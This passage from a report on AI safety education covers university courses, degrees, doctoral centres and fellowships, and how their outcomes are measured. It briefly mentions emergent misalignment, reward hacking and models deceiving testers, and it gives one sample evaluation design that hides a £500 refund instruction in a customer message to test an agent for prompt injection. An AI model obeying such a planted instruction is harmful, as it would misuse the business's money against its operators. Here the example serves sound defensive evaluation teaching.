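| 3 | Guest talk on building a transformer (the design behind language models); overview of alignment | Prepared the midterm |
| 4 | Guest talk on the theory of agents and on corrigibility | Midterm presentations |
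| 5 | Outer and inner alignment | Group discussion of constitutional AI and model steering |
| 6 | Evaluation tools, interpretability and governance; guest talk on agent safety | Prepared the final project |
| 7 | Questions from the whole class | Final presentations and report |

In alignment research, outer alignment means giving a model the right objective, and inner alignment means making sure the trained model pursues it. A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off. In constitutional AI, developers train a model to follow written principles, and in steering they change its internal activity directly.

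A typical session had 100 minutes of lectures or guest talks, an hour of discussion in fixed groups, and half an hour in which the groups presented and took questions from each other. For the midterm, each team chose a failure such as hallucination and sketched a way to test for it and one or two fixes. For the final project, each team wrote a plan of more than two pages for evaluating a risk, but did not have to carry it out. The plan had to cover who could be harmed, which tests to use, what would count as success and why the proposed fixes were suitable.

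Attendance earned 20% of the marks, a team midterm 30% and a team final project 50%, and students needed more than 60% to pass. A student who came to every session could therefore pass if the team earned just over half of the marks for its work. An employer could not tell from the result whether a particular student can plan an evaluation.

### What 19 replies can show

At the end of the course, the university sent all 35 students a voluntary, anonymous questionnaire, and 19 replied. Tan and colleagues report the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of students:

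| Learning goal | Sufficiently achieved | Somewhat achieved | Neutral | Not much achieved | Not at all achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning fundamentals | 13 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Range of applications | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Ethics and safety reasoning | 11 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Sixteen of the 19 respondents (84.2%) were satisfied with the course. For each goal, two students (10.5%) said it was "not at all achieved", and they may well be the same two people. Tan and colleagues suggest that some students knew little machine learning when they arrived, struggled with the compressed timetable, or had expected to write code. Someone may also have misread the scale, since nobody chose "not much achieved".

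Sixteen students did not reply, so the share of the class who were satisfied could be anywhere from 16 of 35 (46%), if none of those students were, to 32 of 35 (91%), if all of them were. The true figure is probably well inside that range, but students who liked a course may be more willing to fill in its questionnaire.

The questionnaire also had no rating question on whether students could plan an evaluation, the main skill the course taught. The closest question, on ethics and safety reasoning, was broader. Tan and colleagues nevertheless write that students reported more confidence in planning evaluations and fixes.

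Even if every student had responded, this kind of survey could not show how much they learned. Without a test at the start, students who already understood machine learning would tick "sufficiently achieved" just like those who learned it in class. Without a comparison group, the effect of the course can't be separated from that of seven weeks of other classes, news and daily chatbot use. Self-reports also rely on the judgment of students who may never have seen a good evaluation plan. Tan and colleagues accept most of these limitations, and plan to add checks before and after the course and to review students' work against a set marking scheme.

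Most students who answered the survey thought the course was worthwhile, and their written comments are useful for improving it. Students asked for small code demonstrations, and some wanted fewer guest talks and more discussion.

Harvard's students were also happy with their course. In Harvard's official evaluation (2025), 35 of the 65 students in the class gave an overall rating, and 28 of them chose "excellent" or "very good". The average was 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. Yet only 5 of 32 students found the course difficult, and one advised future students, "Don't expect to learn more ML". Eighteen of 32 said it had affected their plans for study or work "quite a bit" or "very much so", which is relevant to recruiting people to the field but is not evidence of skill.

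Surveying students before and after a course gives limited evidence of what they learned. *A technical curriculum on language-oriented artificial intelligence in translation and specialised communication* (2026) describes a course for translation students in which 24 people answered the first questionnaire and 15 the second. The share who rated their own IT competence as high or very high rose from 20.9% to 40%, but the number who did so rose only from five to six. Most of the change in the share came from the drop in respondents, and the researchers could not link each student's two sets of answers.

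*The World of AI* (2025), about a course for first-year engineers, compares survey answers from before the course with marks for the final presentations. All five learning outcomes improved by a statistically significant margin, but people usually put more work into a graded presentation than into a survey, so some of the improvement may be due to extra effort. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) compares students' confidence before and after one term, and states that without a control group the results are not causal evidence that the teaching worked.

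### The case for teaching without code

Most people whose work affects AI safety will never train a model. An auditor or a governance specialist needs to recognise a likely failure, ask for the right test and judge whether a proposed fix is adequate. Tan and colleagues argue that these skills transfer to research, product reviews and policy discussions. A course without code can also admit lawyers and doctors. In spring 2026, Pless and Szajnfarber opened a course to graduate students from across their university (*Trustworthy AI Syllabus*, 2026).

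Such a course also needs no computing budget, and nobody spends class time fixing software. In a course of only 24.5 hours, programming labs would have displaced much of the discussion. Students can still go on to do research. One Shibaura team turned its final project into a peer-reviewed workshop paper at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, though one team out of seven is weak evidence.

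The weakness of this approach is that students don't carry out their plans, so they never find out whether the plans would work. A team might propose using a second model to check answers for hallucinations, and never discover that the second model makes the same mistakes. People mostly learn to spot a broken test environment, as METR's evaluators must, by breaking a few themselves.

### The case for replicating papers

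Harvard's AI safety course, *CS 2881R* (2025), requires proofs, probability, basic machine learning and enough Python to train a simple neural network. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), the lecturer, Boaz Barak, told applicants to replicate a version of a paper on "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. Admitted students recreated one of five papers with a small change, such as a different model or dataset. They finished with a paper of 5 to 10 pages and a poster.

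In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, head teaching assistant Roy Rinberg explains why students were asked to recreate the main figure of a published paper. A good assignment is hard to do and easy to check, and this one is both. The results may also be useful to others. Rinberg writes that many safety papers amount to "we tried a thing and it worked", and that universities are well placed to find out when those results fail to hold.

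Barak similarly writes in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025) that he always fears students learn less when lectures become too philosophical and they get too little hands-on experience. Several students agreed and asked in their evaluations for more technical exercises.

Repeating these courses elsewhere would take enough money and staff time for most departments to notice. Barak offered to reimburse about $50 per group for the smaller project and $500 for the final one, although most students spent much less. In UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)*, a company partly supports the homework by giving students access to a service for training models. Staff time is harder to find. Rinberg met most of the Harvard groups personally and thinks the course would not have gone as well with undergraduates. The Harvard course also turned away most of those interested,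 since 274 people filled in the form for a class of 65.

AI tools are a bigger problem. Harvard encourages students to use them, and Rinberg required a change to each paper partly so that students could not just run a coding tool on the original code, but expected that this might stop working. Coding agents have improved a great deal since autumn 2025, so a figure that matches the published one is now weaker evidence that the student understands it. Harvard's groups already had to meet a teaching assistant, and a meeting after the experiment could test their understanding with questions such as "what would happen to this curve if you halved the training data?"

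Replication can also teach students to trust the literature too much. One Harvard student complained that the course "takes current industry work on AI safety as gospel". Barak disclosed in the syllabus that he also works for OpenAI. Adding Princeton's debates would help, because they require someone to argue against each paper.

The better approach depends on the students' future job. Future researchers and evaluators, who will mostly run experiments, should replicate papers. For auditors, governance specialists and general students, a course without code makes sense, but it should show them real model behaviour. Tan and colleagues plan to add five- to eight-minute demonstrations run by an instructor. Students could also read transcripts of a model's failures.

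### A better test of learning

A lecturer could check whether students had learned to plan evaluations by having them write a plan for testing an AI system in the first session and another in the last. Each time, students would get a one-page description of the system and an hour to write the plan alone. Half the class might, for example, get the shop's refund agent first and the medicines chatbot last. The other half would get them in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty would cancel out.

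Someone would then remove the names and dates and shuffle the plans. Two people who had not taught the course would mark each plan separately, without knowing when the student wrote it. A class of 35 would produce 70 plans, and at 15 minutes per plan the two markers would need 35 hours in total.

The marking scheme has to reward substance, because students quickly pick up a course's vocabulary, and markers could use that vocabulary to guess which plans were written later. "Red-team the agent for prompt injection" uses the right terms but doesn't describe a test. A better plan would be to hide an instruction to refund £500 in a customer's message, send 300 versions of it, and count how often the agent obeys. A better way to assess the plans would be for the lecturer to plant known faults in a working agent, carry out each plan, and count the faults found.

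This would measure improvement, but not whether the course caused it. To test that, the lecturer needs similar people who did not take the course, and a popular course already has them among the applicants it turns away. Harvard could have set a minimum standard on its entry task, chosen students at random from the applicants who met it, and asked the rest of that group to write the same two plans in return for a place the following year.

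One class would still be too small to detect a modest effect. With 35 students on the course and 35 in the comparison group, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely marks are spread. If the standard deviation is 15 points out of 100, marks would have to rise about 10 points more on the course than in the comparison group. A real gain of 5 points would usually be missed. Detecting it reliably would take about four times as many students in each group. Several universities could together reach that number in one year if they used the same exercise and marking scheme.

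## What degrees in AI safety have universities and governments set up?

A three-credit elective gives a student about 135 hours on AI safety, while a doctorate gives about four years. The British government has paid for doctorates in safe AI since 2019. Taught master's degrees have developed more slowly, and most of those in this section teach ethics, law or policy, with little on how to test or repair a model.

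### How a centre for doctoral training works

A centre for doctoral training admits a group of PhD students every year and trains them together alongside their individual research. In a traditional British PhD, a student approaches a supervisor, agrees a project and works on it largely alone. Companies, hospitals and regulators join the centres as partners and supply data, guest lectures, placements and sometimes jobs.

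UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which distributes the government's research money, chooses the centres by competition. In its 2018 round, it put £100 million into 16 AI centres, which planned to take 1,000 students over five years. Times Higher Education reported that industry added £78 million and the universities £23 million. In the next round, UKRI (2023) invited 32 teams to expand their outlines into full proposals, and 12 won.

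UKRI gave the 12 winners £117 million, an average of £9.75 million each, and their partners promised another £110 million in cash, facilities or expertise. Northumbria University's share was up to £9 million, according to Bdaily's *Record funding enhances Northumbria’s global reputation for AI research and teaching* (2023). Most of the 12 centres apply AI to another field, such as farming, medicine or the environment. Only the University of York's centre focuses entirely on safety.

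### York's SAINTS centre

York's centre trains people in "Lifelong Safety Assurance of AI-enabled Autonomous Systems" (SAINTS). Autonomous systems are machines or programs that act with little human direction, such as driverless cars. "Lifelong" means that engineers keep checking a system after its launch, including each time they retrain it.

The University of York's *SAINTS CDT* describes a doctorate that takes four years full-time and ends with an 80,000-word thesis. The university plans to admit about 12 students each September for five years, 60 in all. They can come from computer science, engineering, mathematics, health sciences, law, philosophy or sociology, and anyone who cannot program attends a boot camp first. Students spend much of the first six months on taught courses and teamwork, and are assessed both in groups and individually. They then focus on their own research and spend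 a period working for one of the partners.

If York received an average share of UKRI's money, each of the 60 doctorates will cost the public about £160,000. The centre also draws on a scholarship programme funded by a £2 million gift from the philanthropists Irwin and Joan Jacobs, according to the University of York's *£10 million pound Centre dedicated to safety assurance of AI and autonomy*. Students pay no fees. The standard stipend is £20,780 a year, according to the University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)*. For 2026–27, students who qualify as British residents can get £31,000 under the TechExpert pilot scheme, according to WeAreDevelopers' *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. The extra money, roughly £10,000, probably matters because these students could take jobs in industry instead.

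York planned for 12 students in the first cohort, which started in September 2024. After its partners offered more support, the centre ran an extra recruitment round for 2025 and advertised it to computer scientists and sociologists (SAINTS CDT, 2025). The centre has no graduates yet, so it is too early to judge its results.

The alignment of large language models is only a minor part of SAINTS. One of its two research themes is the safety of systems that change over time, including how to test them for unpredictable surroundings and how to update a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The other is how people and AI share control. A student might study how much warning a driver needs before taking back control from the car.

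The centre's partners have similar interests. The University of York's *UKRI AI Centre for Doctoral Training in Lifelong Safety Assurance* lists 35 of them, including the air traffic controller NATS, Jaguar Land Rover, BAE Systems, the Welsh Ambulance Service and the regulator of medicines and medical devices. It lists no developer of leading language models. The centre's introductory reading includes two general papers on machine learning safety, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), but the rest is mostly about assurance, ethics and law.

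Ibrahim Habli, who directs SAINTS, argued at its launch that safety engineers already have suitable methods and "don't need to reinvent the wheel" (University of York, *Doctoral Training Centre for next generation of AI experts established at York*, 2023). He is largely right about a delivery robot, because engineers can describe its job and most of what it will meet on the pavement. This is much harder for a general chatbot, because users might type anything. Safety cases and research on human control will still be useful for AI agents, but a student who wants to know why a model deceives its testers would need a supervisor and methods from elsewhere.

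### The Safe and Trusted AI centre

King's College London and Imperial College London run the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence, whose first students started in 2019. The centre calls a system safe when someone can give some assurance that it behaves correctly, and trustworthy when the average user can have well-placed confidence in it.

The centre chose to specialise in symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules and statements that a person can read and a computer can check. One student is using temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, to build a "shield" for programs that learn by trial and error. If a warehouse robot's rule is "never enter an aisle while a person is in it", the shield blocks any action the robot proposes that would break the rule. The guarantee is strong, but it applies only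 to what the rule covers, and it fails if the robot's sensors miss the person.

This approach is poorly suited to language models because nobody has written a rule in logic that captures "do not mislead the user", and a model's knowledge is stored in billions of numbers that people cannot read as statements. The centre's definition of safety also does not address whether the specification itself is right, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

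The students have worked more closely with language models than the centre originally planned. One of the newer projects that STAI CDT describes is on interpretability and robustness in language models, and another uses mathematical logic to find the loopholes that cause reward hacking. Others are about predicting crime in London and using language models to mark schoolwork. How much a student learns about alignment therefore depends mostly on the project.

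The centre's intake grew from 11 students in 2020 (STAI CDT, *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its Second Cohort*, 2020) to 14 in 2022 and 20 in 2023 (STAI CDT news archive). Its first graduate, Patrick Henriksen, wrote a thesis on verifying, training and repairing neural networks so that they cope with unusual inputs (STAI CDT, 2023). Richard Willis, from the 2020 cohort, went on to a research post on how groups of AI agents cooperate, a project funded by the British government's AI Security Institute (STAI CDT, *Q&A with Richard Willis on his upcoming Postdoctoral role*, 2025). University news pages tend to cover students who did well, so these examples don't show what proportion finished or went into safety work.

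### Five years from announcement to first graduates

SAINTS shows how long this route takes, even when everything goes to plan.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | UKRI's panels accept York's outline proposal |
| July 2023 | Full proposals are due |
| 31 October 2023 | UKRI and York announce the centre |
| 13 December 2023 | Applications open |
| September 2024 | The first cohort starts |
| September 2028 | The first cohort reaches the end of its four years, and the fifth cohort starts |
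| September 2032 | The fifth cohort reaches the end of its four years |

The competition dates come from UKRI, including its *How we work in artificial intelligence*. The application date comes from the University of York's *Applications now open for PhD in Safe AI* (2023). The last two rows follow from the course length and York's plan for five annual intakes.

The first graduate will therefore finish almost five years after the 2023 announcement, and the last of the 60 almost nine years after it. Four years is also close to the minimum time needed to finish. Henriksen started in 2019 and had defended his thesis by December 2023. In the London centre's news archive, the defence of a student from the 2020 cohort appears only in 2025.

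Doctoral students do useful work long before they graduate, so the delay is less of a problem than it looks. The first London cohort worked with Royal Mail in its first year, and later students published papers and took placements in government. The delay matters most to employers who need experienced staff now. They will find such staff sooner through fellowships, which take months.

### Florida's planned master's degree

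The University of Florida is the clearest case of a university designing a taught degree with "AI safety" in its name. The University of Florida's *Education* describes a two-year master's made up of three graduate certificates, each with three courses:

- Socio-Technical Systems, on the ethics of new technology and its social, political and environmental setting.
- Safe AI, on the technical and philosophical foundations of safety, "from risk assessment to building provably safe systems".
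- AI Governance, at the level of an organisation, a country and the world.

Students would finish with a capstone project done with a company. The certificates stack, so someone could presumably take Safe AI alone and the others later.

The degree does not seem to have opened. In April 2026 the University of Florida's *Research and Resources* (2026) still said "we are developing" it. None of the three certificates appears in the university's *Graduate Certificates*, the official list from early 2026, which covers well over a hundred subjects. Applicants may want to ask the university whether it has approved the degree and when teaching starts.

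Technical safety would fill at most three of the nine courses, and the Safe AI certificate also has to cover philosophy. At the usual three credits each, those three courses would take about 405 hours of work. That is much more than any of the electives described earlier, but the other two-thirds of the coursework would suit a governance specialist better than an evaluator. The promise of "provably safe systems" can't yet extend to large language models, because engineers can prove properties of a small controller or a robot's shield, but no one can yet prove that a large language model is safe.

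The University of Florida also already runs a master's in AI Systems. It takes 30 credits, with 18 in core courses, 9 in electives and 3 in a capstone, according to the university's *Degree Requirements*. The Independent Florida Alligator's *UF engineering offers a masters in AI* (2026) reports that Ivan Ruchkin, who sits on the program's curriculum committee, teaches a course called Safe Autonomous Systems. Students there may therefore be able to study technical safety before the dedicated degree exists.

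### Forty places in Valencia

ValgrAI, a graduate school and research network for AI in Spain's Valencia region, ran the first edition of a shorter programme, on AI evaluation, from February to May 2026. ValgrAI's *The world’s first academic programme dedicated to AI Evaluation* lists 90 hours online (lectures, activities and networking), 20 hours of hands-on courses and 40 hours in a final week in Valencia. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for full scholarships for all 40 participants. They earned an "Expert Diploma" worth 15 ECTS credits.

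The programme scheduled 150 hours, less than half of the 375 to 450 hours that 15 ECTS credits represent at 25 to 30 hours each. Such a gap is normal, because credits also count reading, assignments and projects. To fill it, participants would have needed to work 225 to 300 hours on their own, or roughly 13 to 18 hours a week for 17 weeks.

Israel Mason-Williams, a doctoral student at the Safe and Trusted AI centre, took part and described the programme in *Exploring the Science of AI Evaluation* (2026). According to that account, the programme admitted fewer than 7% of its more than 600 applicants. The teaching combined machine learning with statistics, the study of how people interact with computers, and psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities and traits. This mixture suits evaluators, who have to check whether a benchmark for AI models measures what it is meant to, much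 as a psychometrician checks whether a school test measures mathematics or only reading.

Participants prepared their own research for the final week. Mason-Williams presented work with Microsoft Research on how differences in models' behaviour affect their performance on reasoning tasks. He writes that the programme made him better at judging whether an evaluation measures what its designers intended. This is one favourable account, published by his own doctoral centre, and he was already researching AI before he arrived. The programme had 600 applicants for 40 places, so the organisers could use the applicants they rejected as a comparison group.

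ValgrAI describes the programme as a step towards a full master's degree in AI evaluation. Starting with a small diploma seems sensible, since the teachers can find out which sessions work before a university commits to a degree.

### Degrees in ethics, governance and applied AI

The University of Cambridge opened a master's in AI Ethics and Society in October 2021. It takes two years part-time, with online classes and week-long stays at a Cambridge college, so students can keep their jobs. The university's *First Master’s Degree Managing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence Launched by Cambridge* says the degree is for professionals from engineers to HR managers. The curriculum includes machine learning, philosophy, law, policy and race theory. Students learn how to tell whether an AI product is trustworthy and how to guard against biased algorithms. The degree would help a manager who buys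 AI systems or an overseer who has to question them, but it doesn't train people to run evaluations.

The University of Leeds planned to launch a degree with the same name in September 2026. It draws on more than ten disciplines and covers democracy, misinformation and the responsible use of AI in different sectors. The University of Edinburgh has a master's in data and AI ethics that draws on philosophy, law and informatics, according to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *MSc in Data and AI Ethics 2025-26 Entry*.

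Two newer British degrees are closer to government. The MSc in AI, Economics and Policy at Imperial will take its first students in September 2027. Imperial's business school and computing department will teach the degree jointly, according to Lee and Singleton's *Imperial launches UK’s first master’s degree*. Students will learn how AI systems work and study competition, digital markets and regulation, with the option of a research project or an internship. Imperial names regulators such as the Competition and Markets Authority among the organisations that inform the course. The University of Oxford's *New Oxford MSc tackles the challenges of governing AI* (2026) announces a degree that starts from questions of accountability, public benefit and legal responsibility.

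The University of Chicago has taken the opposite approach, with a technical degree that includes some safety. The university's *UChicago launches new master’s degree in applied AI* (2026) describes a nine-month course for people with a strong technical background. From autumn 2027, students will take four core courses and five electives. One core course covers "AI security, safety and governance". If the three subjects get equal time, safety takes up a third of one of the nine courses, or just under 4% of the degree. That is close to the 5% that the German engineering degree described earlier gives to explainable AI, security and ethics together. None of the electives that Chicago names is about safety, although students might be able to do a safety project in the AI practicum.

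### How much technical safety each programme requires

The table ranks the programmes by how much technical safety work every student must do, judging by what the universities publish. It covers only Britain, the United States and Spain, and is not a complete list.

| Programme | First students | Compulsory technical safety |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and Trusted AI, London (PhD) | 2019 | Technical training and a four-year research project, though some projects are only loosely about safety |
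| SAINTS, York (PhD) | 2024 | Taught courses in the first six months, then a thesis on safety that may be legal or philosophical |
| AI evaluation, Valencia (15-credit diploma) | 2026 | Most of 150 scheduled hours, plus a project |
| AI Safety, Florida (planned master's) | None yet | Up to three courses of nine |
| Applied AI, Chicago (master's) | Due 2027 | Part of one course of nine |
| AI, Economics and Policy, Imperial (master's) | Due 2027 | Training in AI systems, but no safety engineering listed |
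| AI Ethics and Society, Cambridge (master's) | 2021 | Some machine learning, but no safety engineering listed |
| AI Ethics and Society, Leeds (master's) | Planned for 2026 | None listed |
| Governing AI, Oxford (master's) | Announced 2026 | None listed |

The order of the first three is debatable. A York law student may do less technical work in four years than a Valencia participant does in four months, while a York computer science student will do far more.

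A low place in the table doesn't make a degree worse. A lawyer who drafts rules for AI companies needs what Oxford and Imperial offer. But an employer looking for someone to test models should not expect an "AI ethics" or "AI governance" graduate to know how. Only the first three programmes train every student largely in safety.

### Claims to be first

York called SAINTS the UK's "first and only" multidisciplinary PhD programme focused solely on AI safety. The London centre had by then been training doctoral students in safe AI for four years. York's claim is still fair given the words "multidisciplinary" and "solely", since the London doctorate focuses on one family of computing methods.

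Imperial describes its degree as the first in the UK to combine technical AI training with economics, law and governance. Cambridge already taught machine learning, law and policy together in 2021, so the new parts of Imperial's degree are economics and the depth of the technical training. Florida may well become the first university to offer an interdisciplinary master's with "AI Safety" in the title, but the degree has not opened yet.

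The weakest claim to be first came from Georgia State University, which started an online graduate certificate in trustworthy AI systems in 2021. Spaces4Learning's *GSU Launches Graduate Certificate Program in Trustworthy AI Systems* (2021) quotes its director, Daniel Takabi, as saying that to the best of his team's knowledge there was "currently no program in trustworthy AI". The London doctorate, with "trusted" in its name, had started two years earlier, so Takabi was probably thinking only of certificates. In the United Arab Emirates, the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government has the "world's first" master's in AI governance for government leaders, according to AcademicJobs' *MBRSG Launches World's First Master's in AI Governance for Government Leaders*. That claim is much narrower because it covers only programs for government leaders.

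ValgrAI's claim to have the first academic programme on AI evaluation looks the most credible of these, because evaluation is a well-defined subject and none of the other programmes here is about it. The list of compulsory modules is more useful to an applicant than any of these claims.

### The case for a dedicated degree

The best argument for a dedicated degree is that it gives students time to study in depth. An evaluator needs to write a test, run it, discover that it measured the wrong thing, and start again. Oxford's one-afternoon labs are too short for that, but with 400 hours or more, a student can repeat this cycle several times under supervision.

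A degree also gives people a qualification that employers recognise. This matters little at METR or Anthropic, which test applicants directly, and much more in a government department or an auditing firm, where the hiring manager may be unable to judge a work sample. But recognition takes time to build. An employer who sees "MS in AI Safety" today has no earlier graduates to compare with and can tell little from the title, as the table shows.

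The third attraction is stable funding, though it lasts for only about five intakes. York has money for 60 studentships, so it can hire staff and sign up partners for years ahead. Valencia has one main philanthropic funder, which could decide to support something else next year. The London centre took five cohorts from its UKRI award, and King's College London is not among the 12 centres that won in 2023. Some students on separately funded projects work alongside the centre's own, which reduces the effect of the award ending.

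### The case against

The survey of American programmes described earlier suggested that approval alone can take one or two years for a new degree, and Florida's experience so far fits that. Once a university has decided to offer one, a taught degree still produces graduates much sooner than a doctorate. Chicago announced its master's in September 2026, and the first nine-month course should finish in the middle of 2028, less than two years later. Certificates and diplomas can be quicker still, and a university can later combine them into a degree, as Florida intends to do.

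A shortage of teachers is harder to overcome. A nine-course master's needs four or five specialists if each teaches two courses a year. When full, SAINTS will have about 48 students at a time, so it needs perhaps a dozen supervisors with four students each. York manages this partly by sharing supervision among departments, including law and philosophy, where supervisors don't have to be machine learning researchers. King's and Imperial share staff. ValgrAI borrowed lecturers from the UK's AI institute, Apollo Research, Google DeepMind and a number of universities. Guest lecturers work well for lectures, but someone still has to read 40 projects and point out the flaws in each participant's experiment.

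Syllabuses also go out of date. The founders of the London centre chose symbolic methods before language models came to dominate the field, and the centre coped because doctoral students pick new topics every year. A taught degree lacks this flexibility, because a university may need committee approval to change a compulsory module. The remedy is to list skills in the official description and let the lecturer choose the examples. A skill such as "design a test, run it and report its uncertainty" will probably stay relevant for ten years, but a module named after this year's training method could be obsolete before the first students graduate.

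The last concern is that someone with only an AI safety degree may struggle to find other work if safety jobs become scarce or turn out to need different skills. The doctoral centres reduce this risk fairly well. York's students keep a home discipline and can use its department, so they can graduate as lawyers or computer scientists who know about safety. A two-year interdisciplinary master's is riskier, particularly for students without a technical degree, because three courses in Safe AI would not make a philosophy graduate an engineer and the three in governance would not replace a law degree.

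For future evaluators and safety engineers, adding a specialist block to an ordinary technical degree seems the better option, and the blocks in the programmes here are already roughly the same length. Florida's Safe AI certificate would take about 405 hours, and the Valencia diploma nominally takes 375 to 450. Florida's master's in AI Systems leaves exactly 9 credits for electives, enough for the certificate's three courses. If the university let students use their electives this way, it could start teaching technical safety to people who already know machine learning without waiting for the rest of the new degree.

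## Do fellowships and short courses outside universities produce AI safety researchers?

Fellowships outside universities take months, while York's first doctorates in safe AI are not due until 2028. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish a fellowship in 2026. Most traced alumni now work in AI safety, but many were already heading into it, and no programme has published a measurement of how many researchers it added to the field.

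### How the programmes work

Reading courses are the easiest way into the field. BlueDot Impact, whose courses grew out of the Cambridge student syllabus described earlier, has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. Its free course *Technical AI Safety* takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. For each of the six units, participants read and write for two or three hours, then spend two hours on Zoom in a discussion with about eight others and a facilitator. They learn what alignment researchers and evaluators are trying to do, but they don't run experiments.

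Bootcamps teach the programming used in AI safety research. ARENA, which runs in London, selects people who already write good Python and are likely to choose safety over general AI development. Its summer 2026 round began with an optional week on neural networks, followed by a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations, and a final week on a project. Participants worked in pairs, with teaching assistants on call. Of 571 applicants, 27 started and 26 finished.

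TARA, an Australian programme, teaches much of ARENA's material to people who can't leave a job or family for five weeks. Its first round met on 14 Saturdays in 2025, in Sydney and Melbourne. It left out reinforcement learning, because the full curriculum would have taken 25 weeks at that pace. Each participant paid a deposit of 150 Australian dollars and got 165 back if they finished, which 19 of the 21 did. The round cost about 900 Australian dollars per person, but volunteers did much of the work and the venues were free.

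ML4Good runs about 12 bootcamps a year in various countries. Each takes around 20 people and costs about €30,000, or €1,500 per person.

Mentored research programmes most closely resemble the job of a safety researcher. SPAR matches people with researchers for part-time projects, and Kairos, which runs it, expects to accept well over 500 people in a single round. LASR Labs takes only 12 to 16 at a time. Anthropic's fellows spend four months on experiments that match the company's research priorities, which also lets the company assess them as potential hires. According to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, over 80% of the first cohort produced papers and more than 40% then joined Anthropic full-time.

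Policy fellowships vary more. Clay, who compiled profiles of fellowship alumni for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, describes the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and ERA, in Cambridge, as focused on research. Talos, a European programme, puts more weight on placing its fellows in jobs. Some policy fellows are already experienced professionals. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists a former senior US Army official who helped write the Defense Department's first framework for governing weapons that use AI.

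| Programme | Length | Intake | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, *Technical AI Safety* | 30 hours | Over 10,000 people since 2022, across all its courses | Reading and discussion |
| TARA, 2025 | 14 Saturdays | 21 of 46 applicants | Programming, then a project |
| ARENA, summer 2026 | Four or five weeks, full-time | 27 of 571 applicants | Programming, then a project |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks, full-time, with an optional extension | About 120 offers to 2,200 applicants | Research with a mentor |

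### How MATS selects and pays its fellows

MATS is the best documented of the mentored programmes. It runs in Berkeley and London and moved to three cohorts a year in autumn 2026. Its advisers rate researchers who apply to be mentors. In one round, MATS generally accepted applicants rated at least 7 out of 10, and added some with lower ratings to broaden the range of research.

MATS says it selects applicants in three stages. Applicants first fill in a form, take a 20-minute reasoning test and name two referees. Those who pass and want to do experimental work then take one or two assessments, including a coding test of three to five hours. After that, applicants choose "streams", which are research agendas led by one or more mentors. The mentors read the applications, often interview people or set them a task, and rank the ones they want. MATS makes its offers by matching the mentors' rankings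 with the applicants' own.

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, according to an unsigned analysis from MATS (2026). A language model graded a first screening test and scored the materials of those who passed, and the top 600 or so went on to the mentors. MATS made about 120 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list. The acceptance rate of 5.5% is within the 4% to 7% that MATS gives as its usual range. MATS bars applicants from using a language model to write any part of the application unless a particular test allows it.

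MATS fellows in summer 2027 will each receive a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing time, and housing, food and travel. The year before, MATS (2026) offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing time. Fellows usually work on their own project. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and also see a research manager, who helps them plan the work and deal with whatever is holding it up. Midway through they submit a research plan, and at the end they present a poster.

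Most fellows then stay on for an extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS decides on applications based on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the plan and poster. It accepts more than 80% of applicants and pays them $7,680 a month. Someone who does the 12 weeks and a full year's extension would receive about $111,000 in stipends over 15 months, which is long enough to finish a serious piece of research. MATS has also launched a residency of 6 to 24 months for researchers with an ambitious agenda of their own.

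### How many alumni work in AI safety

In a 2024 report on its impact, MATS wrote that 78% of the alumni who answered its survey were working on alignment, or about 56 of 72 people. The response rate was 46%, so about 85 alumni didn't reply. The true share could be anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on how many of those 85 worked on alignment. People who had left the field probably had less reason to answer, so the true figure was more likely below 78% than above it.

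The same survey has another 78% figure that is easy to confuse with this one. It is the share of respondents who said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, so it is about papers and combines people who were fairly sure with people who were only guessing.

MATS later put the share of its alumni working in AI safety at about 80%, and Żurek reports that this covered people who took part before 2025. MATS now reports on its site that 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in "alignment, transparency, and security". The lower figure includes a further year of fellows, who have had less time to find jobs, so it doesn't show that alumni are leaving.

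Clay used LinkedIn profiles rather than a survey to track 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI, ERA and Talos. About 80% seemed to be working in AI safety. Clay calls this result directional because the work was quick, used AI tools to extract the data, and relied on judgement rather than a written definition of an AI safety job. The dataset also leaves out anyone who did not list the fellowship. It has 218 people from MATS, which counted 446 fellows at the time, so it probably covers about half of them. People who left for unrelated careers might well drop the fellowship from their profiles, which would make the 80% figure too high.

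When readers asked how many alumni had gone to the companies that build the most advanced models, Clay roughly estimated that 4.5%, or around 30 people, worked there outside the safety teams. Whether that counts as a success depends on what they do, which the data don't include.

About 21% of people in the dataset had done at least one other fellowship, and 11% had done one afterwards (20% for ERA and 7% for MATS). A second fellowship can be a sensible way to finish a career change, but a programme that counts it as "working in AI safety" will look better than one that counts only jobs.

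### Did the programme make the difference?

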